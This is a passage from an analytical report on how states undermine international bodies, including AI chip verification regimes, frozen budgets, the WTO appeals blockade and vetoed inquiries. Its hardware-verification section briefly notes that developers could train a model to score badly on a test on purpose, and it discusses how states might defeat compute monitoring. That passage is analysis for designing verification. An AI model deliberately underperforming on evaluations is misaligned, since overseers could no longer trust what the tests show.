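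A registry depends on the right to track chips from the factory to the data centre. This should be manageable, since the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. But only three of the eight proposals include inspections of chip factories. If the few governments that host these companies refused to let inspectors in, the body would have to start its count from figures supplied by the chips' owners.

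Public information could replace only part of what inspectors are not allowed to see. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate large facilities that hold about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but an inspector cannot learn from a chip's ownership where it is or what it is doing.

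### How one exemption can defeat several layers

A single legal exemption can block several verification methods that work independently of each other. A clause that kept inspectors out of military data centres would rule out network taps and sensors there, along with any physical check that the chips' security features were intact. The state could also forbid staff at those sites to speak to inspectors, which would leave foreign intelligence as almost the only source of information about them.

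The arithmetic of compute accounting shows why this matters even if every other site is open. Inspectors start with the hours that all the chips could have worked and subtract the hours they have verified:

unexplained hours = (chips × hours) − verified hours

If the unverified chip-hours are fewer than a forbidden training run would need, the state has kept its promise. Suppose inspectors examine a 30-day period at a data centre with 10,000 chips, which could have worked 7.2 million hours in total. If they verify 6.9 million of those hours, the remaining 300,000 are too few for a forbidden run that needs 5 million.

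Suppose the same state has an exempt military site with another 10,000 chips. The unexplained total rises to 7.5 million hours, and the inspectors can no longer conclude anything, even though they have the same access to the first site as before. The state may have used the military chips only to plan supplies or translate documents. To give others any confidence, it would have to limit the size of the exempt site and let someone check the limit.

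Interrupting monitoring does similar damage. In this example, the chips at the open site could do 5 million hours of work in 21 days. If the state switched off the monitors for that long and kept no trustworthy records, inspectors could return and count every chip but not find out what the chips had been used for. After a similar gap in monitoring uranium, inspectors can at least weigh what is left. A treaty that let a state suspend monitoring during a dispute, as Iran did with its cameras, would therefore be especially risky for AI.

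The right to reject individual inspectors could also do more harm in AI than in nuclear work, because fewer people would have the necessary skills and many of them would come from the companies or countries under inspection.

### Reporting compliance and nothing else

Some rules that protect secrets at chemical plants would also work in data centres. Inspectors could count servers with the screens off, enter a random sample of rooms and run tests that give only a yes or no answer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in.

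Checking what the chips did requires more sensitive information. One way to protect that information is to repeat part of the declared work in a small data centre that both sides trust not to leak it. Another is to use a protected area inside a chip that runs only code both sides have approved, so one side can test the other's model without seeing its weights or revealing the test. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government.

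*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious device. A second processor, sealed in a case with the AI chip, would see all the information going in and out. It would combine its records with those from other chips and sign a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X total FLOP" (FLOP is a count of calculations). Inspectors would learn that the state had stayed under the limit, but not the exact amount of computing or the training method. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign statements.

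Such a device would come close to revealing nothing except compliance, the condition under which a deal is always possible in Coe and Vaynman's model. It would address the objection that inspectors are spies better than a promise of confidentiality could, but it would not satisfy a government that objects to the limit itself.

The same device could also enforce rules. Its owners could set it to block training runs that lack a licence, or to stop the chip if it misses a regular update, perhaps every three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could control the rules. A government might accept a device that reports on its chips but reject one that foreigners could use to shut them down, which would be a reasonable objection. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. Negotiators could also separate reporting from enforcement and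 ask first for reporting alone.

Nobody has shown that the whole system works against a state that wants to defeat it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they are promoting their own design and admit that early versions may be less secure. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, found plausible answers to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Older chips may need new equipment or have to be replaced. Each side would also have to trust the factories that made the devices, which would be hard for China if the chips are American designs and for the United States if they are Chinese.

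Some problems would remain even with perfect hardware. A device might prove that a model had scored below a limit on a test, but developers could have trained the model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues think this is very hard to rule out without exposing details of the training. Baker and colleagues add that compliance with a technical limit does not show that the limit makes anyone safer.

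Scher and Thiergart stress that until the technology is ready, physical access for inspectors can make up for much of what is missing. They estimate that one version of the sealed device could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips, but most of the methods they review need years of research. Barnett describes a last resort for states that trust none of the technical checks, in which they switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. This would reveal very little about the models, but the state would lose all the economic value of the chips while they were off. Even this check requires the state to let inspectors into the building, so if a government refuses all physical access until better hardware arrives, the body can verify almost nothing in the meantime.

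## Controlling the secretariat's money and staff

Member states also decide how much money a secretariat gets, when the money arrives and, to some extent, who works there. A state can therefore reduce the number of inspections a body's staff carry out without changing its mandate or access rights.

### Freezing the budget

Members can freeze a budget in two ways. Zero real growth lets the budget rise with inflation so that it buys the same amount each year, while zero nominal growth fixes the cash figure, which buys less each year as prices rise. After n years of inflation at rate i, a fixed sum keeps 1/(1 + i)ⁿ of its value. After ten years of 3 per cent inflation, that is 1/1.03¹⁰, or about 0.74, so the body loses about 26 per cent of its purchasing power without any member voting for a cut.

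That calculation assumes a constant workload. If the workload also grows by 3 per cent a year, the money for each task falls by about 45 per cent over the decade. Even under zero real growth, it would fall by 26 per cent.

The IAEA has had a tight budget for much of the past forty years. In the mid-1980s the Geneva Group, an informal alliance of the largest contributors, pressed for zero real growth in budgets across the UN system. According to Inter Press Service, this policy essentially froze the agency's budget until 2003, and small increases followed, partly under American pressure. In 2013 the director general asked for real growth of 2.1 per cent in 2014. The Board agreed to 0.3 per cent, and to none for 2015, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Budget* (2013).

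For 2026 and 2027 the IAEA secretariat proposed that the budget rise only with inflation, but members agreed only to a budget with no increase at all. The regular budget stayed at €442.1 million, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The agency lost a 3.8 per cent adjustment for rising prices in each year. Because these losses compound, the shortfall is about €17 million in 2026 and €34 million in 2027, or €51 million in all. Over the previous ten years the agency had gained 20 members, and it was applying safeguards to a record amount of nuclear material.

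It is hard to say who wanted this freeze. The EU warned that repeated freezes would not be sustainable, but supported the 2027 budget "in the spirit of consensus". The G77 (2026), the main group of developing countries, also accepted the 2026–2027 budget, but called it a significant compromise that gave some programmes less than they needed.

### Money with a purpose attached

A body with a frozen budget has to look for voluntary contributions. In the proposed budget for 2024 and 2025, regular dues made up only 57 per cent of the money the IAEA expected, according to VCDNP (2023). For 2026, the agency's regular budget covers €436.1 million of its planned operational work and leaves €159.4 million uncovered. Donors therefore decide whether more than a quarter of the planned work goes ahead. Their contributions can also fall, as in 2024, when voluntary cash contributions to the IAEA dropped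 by 11.4 per cent.

Donors gain power when they fund programmes outside an agency's regular budget, as two former practitioners, John Carlson and John Tilemann, describe in *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, a column for APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific security experts. Some governments insisted on keeping the watchdog's regular budgets small, then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. All members together set the priorities for the regular budget, but a donor can set them alone for the money it gives separately. The United States has long given a lot of money this way, and China has also become a significant donor.

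The IAEA does not use voluntary contributions to pay inspectors' salaries, according to a US government audit that the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter summarised. This protects inspectors from depending on a few states, but it also means that a frozen regular budget limits how many inspectors the agency can employ.

A secretariat cannot enforce a voluntary pledge. *Budget Battles at the UN* (Datt, 2025), a study for the campaign group International Service for Human Rights, reports that China promised the UN human rights office $3.2 million for 2014 to 2017. The office reportedly had to write off the whole sum, although China did give $100,000 in 2017.

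### Late and unpaid dues

A secretariat cannot collect unpaid dues. The United States owes 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China 20 per cent, so either can cause a cash shortage on its own by not paying. The table uses figures from UN briefings, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026).

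| Date | Unpaid dues to the regular budget | Who owed them |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $1.87 billion | United States, $1.5 billion |
| End of 2025 | $1.57 billion | Almost all the United States; Venezuela came next with $38 million |
| 30 April 2026 | $2.8 billion | United States, $2.04 billion; China, $429 million; Japan, $152 million |
| September 2026 | $1.46 billion | One member, over 90 per cent |

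The April figure includes money owed by many members that pay later in the year. The Indian diplomat who gave the September figure did not name the main debtor, but it was probably the United States, which owed $2.04 billion in April and paid $725 million in September. That leaves about $1.3 billion, or 90 per cent of the September total.

China eventually pays in full, but it has often paid late. According to Datt, its money arrived in late September in 2022, in mid-November in 2023 and on 27 December in 2024. Money that arrives in late December cannot fund an investigation that staff should have carried out in June. China's mission blamed procedural delays and argued that these were different from the largest contributor's long-term failure to pay. The distinction is fair, and in September 2026 China paid $641.4 million, much earlier in the year than in 2024. But UN managers also struggled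 because they did not know when China would pay.

The UN's own rules make the shortage worse, because it must return unspent money to members as credits against their future dues, even if it never received that money. Suppose the budget is 100 and one member fails to pay its share of 20. The UN can spend only 80, but it must still give members credits worth 20, so it collects less the next year as well. Catherine Pollard, the UN's top management official, warned in its *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026) that it would have to return about $1.3 billion in 2027 "that we could not spend because we did not collect".

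UN Geneva's *UN faces deepening financial crisis, urges members to pay up* (2025) reports that the UN had cut spending and frozen hiring by May 2025. The UN then abolished 2,900 posts from the start of 2026, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly approves $3.45 billion UN regular budget for 2026* (2025). In May 2026 Pollard said the regular budget had only enough cash to last until mid-August.

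The IAEA faced the same deadline that summer. Carlson and Tilemann put the combined American and Chinese share of its budget at 45 per cent and say that both countries have increasingly paid late. More than half of the members had yet to pay, according to the EU's statement to the Board, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency*.

The penalty for not paying is weak. An IAEA member loses its vote only when it owes two years' dues. The UN has the same limit, which Venezuela has passed. A large contributor can therefore withhold more than a year's dues and keep its vote. The American payment of September 2026 came to roughly one year's dues.

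### Refusing to pay for posts

A general cash shortage affects all of a body's work, but a state can also use the budget to hinder a single investigation. The UN Human Rights Council can order an inquiry into abuses in a country, but the General Assembly's Fifth Committee decides whether the inquiry gets staff. A 21-member advisory committee reviews each request first, and its recommendation takes effect unless the Fifth Committee decides otherwise.

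Datt read six years of unpublished negotiating drafts and interviewed 37 diplomats, officials and experts. The drafts and voting records show that governments which agree on little else have tried to remove money from inquiries.

| Year | Who proposed the cut | Target | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | African Group | Expert on sexual orientation and gender identity | 65 | 82 | 16 |
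| 2021 | Iran | A post supporting the expert on Iran | 16 | 70 | 64 |
| 2023 | Sudan | Investigation of Sudan | 34 | 72 | 38 |
| 2024 | Israel | Council mandates related to Israel | 7 | 136 | 10 |
| 2024 | Russia, China and seven others | Investigations of several countries, including Iran, North Korea and Belarus | 15 | 79 | 52 |

In 2020, the United States made a broader proposal to remove all $22.3 million that the human rights office used to support the Council, but it never put the proposal to a vote.

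All these attempts failed, but the less visible cuts recommended by the advisory committee usually went through. In the budgets for 2021 to 2025, the human rights office asked for 312 new posts, and the advisory committee opposed 124. For 2024, human rights accounted for 22.5 per cent of all the cuts the committee recommended, although human rights work receives no more than about 7 per cent of the regular budget. When Russia and China asked for much deeper cuts and Western and Latin American states asked to restore the posts, the two sides could not agree, so the advisory committee's recommended figure was kept. Over five years, the Fifth Committee reversed only two of the advisory committee's recommendations on the office's staff.

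Members of the advisory committee are supposed to act as independent experts. But in August 2025 a UN directory listed six of the 21 as members of their countries' diplomatic missions, including those of Germany, India, Japan and the United Kingdom. Several diplomats told Datt that some members take instructions from their governments, and they named the Chinese and Russian members most often.

The cash shortage gave the advisory committee another opportunity to cut the human rights office's staff. The Secretary-General proposed abolishing 105 of the office's posts for 2026, and the committee recommended abolishing 117, according to ISHR, which published Datt's study.

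China says it wants efficiency, and it has also sought savings elsewhere in the budget as its dues have risen. But cost is not its only concern, since in 2023 it tried to restore six posts that the advisory committee had cut from a programme on economic and social rights, which China had helped to create. Whatever the motive, denying staff to an inquiry that members have already approved clearly weakens the body from within.

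### Lending staff and removing the head

Governments also influence who works for a body. By custom, an American leads the World Bank and a European leads the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Governments lend experts to other bodies and continue to pay them. This gives a poor secretariat skills it could not otherwise afford, but an expert who expects to return to a government job has reason to keep that government happy. The UN inspection body in Iraq in the 1990s relied heavily on lent staff, which helped the CIA penetrate its teams. The organisation that replaced it in 1999 employed its inspectors as UN staff.

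A powerful member can get the head of a secretariat removed, as happened to José Bustani. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. Its members re-elected him without opposition in 2000, for a term that was due to run until 2005. In early 2002 the United States demanded that he leave, accusing him of financial mismanagement and of taking initiatives without consulting members.

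Bustani blamed his removal on his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors would have gone there while Washington was making its case against Saddam Hussein. The United States denied that this was its reason. It first asked the Executive Council for a vote of no confidence, which fell short of the required two-thirds majority. It then called a special session of all members, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the votes of fewer than half of the 98 states taking part were enough to remove him.

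Bustani complained to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 the tribunal set aside his dismissal, holding that members could not end the appointment at their own discretion, because the head of an international body needs protection from political pressure. It awarded him his pay for the rest of the term and €50,000 in moral damages. But by then the OPCW had had a new director-general for a year, and the United States had invaded Iraq.

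Some states that voted to dismiss Bustani may have sincerely doubted his management, and the vote does not show why the United States wanted him removed. But later heads of the OPCW knew that a major contributor could have them dismissed and that a court would help them only afterwards.

### Does independence improve performance?

The political scientist Ranjit Lall compared about 50 international organisations in *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), using donor governments' evaluations of their performance. Organisations whose staff had more freedom from states in practice tended to perform better, while formal independence, as set out in an organisation's rules, made little difference. Lall found that staff were more likely to have this freedom if their work was technically complex or if they had lasting partnerships with outside groups that would defend them, such as charities and companies.

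This fits Gray's finding that organisations decline when they lack capable and independent staff. But Lall's measure of performance partly reflects what donors like, and states may leave an organisation alone because it already works well.

Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) helps explain why written rules offer so little protection. He argues that international organisations follow their formal rules most of the time, but that a leading power can take informal control when it cares enough about the outcome. The other members accept this because they want that power to stay, and because it does not interfere too often. His main example is the IMF, where the United States holds only about a sixth of the votes, yet countries that mattered to the US government could get loans on easier terms.

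If Stone is right, years of good routine work are weak evidence of how a secretariat will behave in a case that a powerful member cares about. The OPCW inspected chemical plants without much American interference before and after Bustani's removal.

### Why members want control of the money

Members have good reasons to keep a secretariat short of money. Officials can waste it, and they have an interest in larger budgets and more staff. In 2005 an independent inquiry found serious mismanagement in the UN's oil-for-food programme for Iraq. Budget pressure can also produce savings, and the IAEA found savings of €4.4 million for 2026 and 2027.

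Large contributors also complain that countries that pay very little can vote for new tasks and leave others to pay most of the cost. The United States and China together owe 42 per cent of the UN's regular budget but have 2 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly. If a secretariat goes beyond its mandate, a threat to its budget may be the quickest way to stop it.

These arguments justify voting for a smaller budget much better than they justify refusing to pay an agreed one. The IAEA's members voted for their freeze under the agency's rules, and the secretariat could plan for it. A state that withholds its dues overrides a decision other members have already made, and the secretariat can't plan around a payment that may not come. Concern about waste is also a poor reason to cut off money for a single investigation, especially if the government proposing the cut is the one under investigation.

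### What an AI secretariat would cost

The UN's AI panel has little protection from any of these pressures. The resolution that created it does not set the number of staff, and the UN offices that support it have been losing posts. AI companies may be among its donors. Donations must be made public, so outsiders could see if a company had paid for a study of its own industry, but the panel would still depend on the money.

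A body that tested models would need many more specialists, and companies pay them far more than governments do. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, while leading American companies offered experienced researchers several hundred thousand dollars, often with shares. The next table uses assumed figures for a body with 100 evaluators and €20 million a year for computing.

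| Pay policy | Full cost per evaluator | 100 evaluators | Total with computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to public-sector pay | €200,000 | €20 million | €40 million |
| Closer to company pay | €500,000 | €50 million | €70 million |

Even the higher total is only about 40 per cent of the €171.4 million that the IAEA budgeted for nuclear verification in 2026. Governments could easily afford it, but the pay rules might be a greater obstacle. The UN's common salary system uses the American federal civil service as its benchmark and would not normally allow salaries close to those at AI companies. A state that wanted a weak evaluator could insist on the normal scale and truthfully say that it was treating all international staff alike.

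A budget freeze would also hurt this body more than most. If the cost of an evaluator rose by 10 per cent a year and the staff budget stayed fixed in cash terms, the body could afford only 62 of its 100 evaluators after five years. If the budget instead rose with general inflation of 3 per cent a year (zero real growth), it could afford 72.

The body might then borrow staff from national AI institutes or from the companies. These staff would know the models well, but they might have to judge a former colleague's work, or report a dangerous capability to an organisation that includes a rival of their home state.

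If an international AI body used the UN's scale of dues, the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers are based, would together owe 42 per cent of its budget. A full payment that arrived six months late could still do lasting damage, because a company might have released a model, sold it to millions of people and replaced it with a newer one before the evaluators could start work.

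## Letting investigations and courts lapse

When a mandate or post ends unless members agree to renew it, a single state can often stop the work altogether by refusing, usually without breaking any rule. A budget cut, by comparison, leaves the body with fewer people to do the work. A lapse also takes away a mandate or post the body already has, whereas blocking an agenda or report, as in the weapons talks, delays a decision that members may still take later.

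A hostile state can close a body more easily if the body's mandate expires unless members agree to renew it. The other members then need that state's agreement, and it can ask for changes in return. If the mandate is open-ended, the hostile state has to persuade the others to close the body. Frequent renewals increase the risk. If each annual renewal has a one in ten chance of being blocked, independent of other years, a body has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of lasting ten years.

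End dates also have legitimate uses. They make governments check whether a temporary inquiry is still worth its cost, and a state may accept a one-year inquiry when it would never accept a permanent one.

### How the WTO lost its appeal judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members and rules on disputes between them about tariffs, subsidies and other trade measures. If talks fail, a panel of three experts hears the complaint. The losing side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, in effect a standing court of seven judges.

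The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) makes it hard for a state to escape a ruling. Members use reverse consensus to set up a panel, adopt its report or authorise retaliation against a state that ignores the report, so a ruling fails only if every member objects, including the one that won. Before 1995, the losing state could block the ruling.

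An accused state can still gain some time by turning down the first request for a panel. The United States did this on 24 November 2026, when Brazil complained about extra American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). China had done the same in February to a European complaint about patents. In both cases the complainant can get its panel by asking again.

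Members of the World Trade Organization appoint the judges of its appeals court by consensus, so one objection can keep a seat empty. Judges serve four-year terms and can be reappointed once, and three must hear each appeal. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment, and the court emptied as the judges' terms ran out.

| Date | Who left | Judges remaining |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández | 6 |
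| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim, who resigned to become a minister in South Korea | 5 |
| December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche | 4 |
| September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing | 3 |
| December 2019 | Ujal Singh Bhatia and Thomas Graham | 1 |
| November 2020 | Hong Zhao | 0 |

The loss of the appeal judges also disabled the panels. Once a state has appealed, members may not consider the panel's report until the appeal is complete, which cannot happen without judges. Trade lawyers call this an "appeal into the void". A losing state can therefore block a ruling against itself, as it could before 1995, even though the rule on adopting reports has not changed.

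Whether the United States is breaking a rule is less clear than in most lapses. Under the text, vacancies "shall be filled as they arise", and Colombia, which speaks for 132 members on the subject, treats this as an obligation. But the duty falls on the members together, and the same text requires them to decide by consensus. A right to object would mean little if a member always had to agree. The Appellate Body would usually settle such a question of law for good.

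### Appeals that nobody can hear

On 24 February 2026 the United States blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's Appellate Body for the 95th time. It also appealed to that body, which has no judges, against a panel ruling for China on American tax credits, as Kanth (2026) reports in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*. China said it was disappointed, and the United States replied that the panel had missed a chance to address China's own industrial policies.

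Other governments have also appealed into the void. Indonesia appealed a ruling on its raw materials while the European Union was offering it arbitration, according to *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The EU complained that Indonesia had in effect blocked a final outcome. But in November 2025, after the EU lost a case about its duties on Indonesian stainless steel, both it and Indonesia appealed into the void. The EU says it had repeatedly offered Indonesia arbitration in that dispute too.

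There seems to be no agreed count of these appeals. In September 2026 the head of the WTO's legal affairs division gave a total of 25, four of them from the past year, according to Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). Yet the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) already listed appeals pending in 25 disputes at the end of 2022. The encyclopedia article *Appellate Body* puts the total at 32 rulings by April 2025, including 11 from disputes against the United States and 2 from disputes it started. Some counts probably include appeals already pending in December 2019. The true figure is probably between 25 and the mid-thirties, depending on what is counted.

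Sources also differ on how losing states usually behave. IISD's *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, from a think tank on sustainable development, finds that they have generally appealed, leaving many disputes unresolved. The WTO's legal director stresses that many countries have chosen not to appeal so that the winner can move on to enforcement. Both can be true, since a government may appeal only its more damaging defeats.

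The WTO's director general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a "myth" that the system has stopped working, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Despite the paralysis, members had brought 55 new cases by October 2026, or about eight a year, compared with 39 in 2018 alone. New American steel tariffs made 2018 unusually busy, so the lapse cannot explain the whole fall.

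A state's option to appeal can change a settlement even before the state uses it. China and Türkiye asked in November 2026 for more time before members considered a panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles. India and Taiwan obtained a similar delay in April in a case about technology tariffs, on terms that still let either side appeal before the report was considered. Delay gives both sides time to negotiate, and some disputes are settled that way. But the winner knows that the loser can make the ruling worthless at any time by appealing, so it has reason to accept less than the panel awarded.

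Some governments that win WTO disputes have looked for ways to enforce the rulings themselves. In 2021 the EU changed its law so that it can retaliate against a state that refuses arbitration and appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. When a government retaliates on its own authority, no one is required to check that the retaliation is no larger than the damage done, as an arbitrator can under the WTO's rules.

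### The American complaints and the replies

American objections to the Appellate Body predate the blockade. In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, because it disliked how he had decided several cases. The first Trump administration refused every appointment. The Biden administration continued the refusal, and in July 2023 it circulated a reform paper that contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), by the trade specialists Peter Ungphakorn and Robert Wolfe.

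A report by the US Trade Representative in 2020 set out the main complaints:

- Judges took longer than 90 days over appeals, although the rules say that "in no case" may they do so.
- Some finished cases after their terms had ended, without members' permission.
- They reviewed panels' findings of fact, although appeals cover only law.
- They expected panels to follow earlier rulings, which no member had agreed to treat as precedent.
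- They created obligations that governments had never negotiated, above all in limiting duties on goods sold abroad at unfairly low prices.

In November 2026 the United States reminded members that it had identified 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019. The American delegation links the complaint to democracy, arguing that the limits on judges keep the country from becoming subject to rules "that the U.S. Congress has not approved" (USTR, *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting*, 2026).

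The complaint about deadlines is hard to rebut from the text, but the court's defenders note that appeals had become longer and more complicated and that empty seats slowed the judges further. The court's working procedures let judges finish their cases, and members had tolerated the practice for years. Other members defend the use of precedent, arguing that companies cannot plan if two panels interpret the same sentence differently.

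Overreach is the hardest charge to judge, because a ruling on an ambiguous text often looks like new law to the losing side. Members can correct the judges by adopting an official interpretation of the rules, but this requires the support of three-quarters of the membership. The United States can fairly say that it has little hope of winning such a vote, though other members can reply that it may be wrong about what they agreed.

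In 2019 the New Zealand diplomat David Walker drafted a decision that would have restated the 90-day limit, confined appeals to questions of law and stated that rulings do not create precedent. The United States rejected it as insufficient, arguing that members first had to explain why judges had ignored rules that were already clear. That question was reasonable, but the other members had by then offered to meet several of the objections, and the United States still did not say what text would satisfy it.

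The blockade fits the definition of weakening from within even if every US criticism of the judges is correct. It stops appeals from being heard in all disputes, including those between countries that have no quarrel with the judges. It has also hurt the United States, which has filed 124 complaints, more than any other member. When the United States wins a ruling now, the losing state can block it by filing an appeal that no one can hear.

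### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020 the EU, China, Brazil and 13 other participants set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). The WTO's rules already let two members send a dispute to arbitration. MPIA participants promise in advance to use arbitration for appeals against one another and not to appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear cases. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal, and their award is binding. The winner can enforce it through the WTO's ordinary procedures.

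By March 2026 it had 34 participants, according to their ministers' statement in the WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026). Japan, Britain, Malaysia and Pakistan had joined after it began, and Barbados, Liechtenstein and Moldova had joined only weeks earlier. The participants make up 61 of the WTO's 166 members if the EU and each of its 27 countries are counted separately. The United States, India, Indonesia and South Korea do not take part.

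The arrangement can hear a dispute only if both sides belong to it, so its share of WTO members overstates the share of possible disputes it can hear. If the EU counts as one litigant, the WTO has 139 litigants, which make 9,591 possible pairs. The arrangement's 34 participants make 561 pairs, or about 6 per cent. Its participants account for a far larger share of trade, since they include the EU, China and Japan, but it cannot hear any case that involves the United States.

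Arbitrators have decided two appeals under the arrangement in more than five years. The first, in December 2022, was between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries, and the second, in July 2025, was between the EU and China over patents. That is a small number, but participants may also settle or accept a panel's ruling because they know an appeal would be heard.

In *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, Pelc used states' trade policies from the period before the arrangement was created to study why they joined. They seem to have joined mainly so that they could bring challenges. A state that mostly expects to be a defendant has less reason to join, because the lack of a working Appellate Body protects it. In *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025) expect the Appellate Body to stay empty for years and hope that the arrangement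 will eventually become an appeals system for every member. Van den Bossche used to be one of the Appellate Body's seven judges.

### Reform after Yaoundé

In 2022 WTO members set a 2024 deadline for restoring a working dispute system. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led the talks until his government reportedly dismissed him in February 2024. A new chair took over in May, and the members missed the deadline. Ungphakorn and Wolfe found that positions had moved closer only on developing countries' access to the system.

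The ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 closed without an overall ministerial declaration, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). A day of talks on reform produced nothing meaningful. Third World Network, a group that follows trade talks, reported that the chair's summary put off further work on disputes until "conditions are ripe and all are ready to engage". Since 1998 the members had renewed an agreement not to charge customs duties on digital products such as software, but at Yaoundé they could not reach consensus and let it lapse.

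In October the WTO's General Council met for two days and took no concrete decisions on reform either (McLoone, 2026, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). That autumn members held information sessions, including one on making panel reports final. This would stop states from blocking rulings by appealing to an Appellate Body that can't hear cases, but a state that lost because of a panel's mistake would have no way to correct it.

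The United States has little reason to hurry, because the WTO's court stays empty until members agree, and it prefers an empty court to the old one. It said in April that talks could not be productive until other members had reflected on whether a reformed system was possible. It also objects to restoring the court while talks continue. In November 2026, Colombia presented the members' proposal to start appointing judges, which had by then been put forward 102 times, and the United States again refused. Yet members broadly agree that the WTO should keep deciding by consensus, the rule that lets the United States block the appointments.

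### The inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria

In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism to find out who was carrying out chemical attacks in Syria. Its staff came from the UN and the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. At the time, the OPCW's own inspectors could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. Russia, Syria's ally, supported the inquiry, and the Council renewed it for a year in 2016. By then the investigators had blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and the armed group Islamic State for a mustard gas attack.

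The mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017 unless the Council renewed it. In the mandate's last four weeks, Council members voted on four draft resolutions.

| Date | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October | One more year | 11 in favour, 2 against; Russian veto |
| 16 November | American draft to renew the inquiry | 11 in favour, 2 against; Russian veto |
| 16 November | Bolivian draft, with changes Russia wanted | Too few votes in favour |
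| 17 November | Japanese draft for 30 more days | 12 in favour, 2 against; Russian veto |

In October Russia said it first had to read the investigators' next report, the broadcaster DW reported. That was a fair request, since the report was due within days and the mandate had more than three weeks left. The report blamed the Syrian government for an April sarin attack that killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia rejected the finding and called for thorough reform of the inquiry, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*.

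Some of the Russian criticism had substance. The investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, for security reasons, and opponents of the Syrian government had handled some of their samples. The investigators answered that the chemistry of the sarin matched the government's stocks. Bolivia's draft would have extended the inquiry but set aside its finding on the town until investigators had re-examined it. Most of the Council rejected this, so each side had refused a renewal on the other's terms.

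The Japanese draft is better evidence of what Russia wanted. It would have extended the inquiry by thirty days without committing Russia to anything. Japan's ambassador, Koro Bessho, said he had proposed it to allow for more discussion, since all the members agreed that the inquiry should continue (United Nations). Russia's veto "effectively" ended the mission, according to the Oman Observer's *Russia again vetoes bid to renew Syria chemical attacks probe* (2017). If Russia had preferred a reformed inquiry to none, it would have had good reason to allow the extension, even if it expected the extra month to change nobody's mind.

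On 7 April 2018, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus, at a time when no international body could name a culprit. Britain then called a special session of the OPCW's members, who have no vetoes and can decide by a two-thirds majority if they fail to reach consensus. On 27 June 2018 they voted 82 to 24, with 71 votes needed, to let the organisation identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

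Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the vote changed the Chemical Weapons Convention without a formal amendment. The majority replied that the convention already required members to deal with breaches, which they could hardly do without knowing who was responsible. The text at least partly supports the majority because it gives members broad powers over compliance, but it does not mention attribution.

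The OPCW's new team published its first report in April 2020 and had published four by February 2024. Three blamed the Syrian air force, including for the attack in Douma, and one blamed Islamic State. In 2021, after the first two reports, the OPCW's members suspended Syria's right to vote.

### The panel on North Korea

Since 2006 the Security Council has imposed sanctions on North Korea over its nuclear weapons and missiles. From 2009 a panel of eight experts investigated how states and companies evaded the sanctions, and reported to the Council and its sanctions committee. The Council renewed the panel every year from 2010 to 2023. On 28 March 2024, 13 members voted for the next renewal and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. The panel's mandate expired on 30 April, as Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) recounts.

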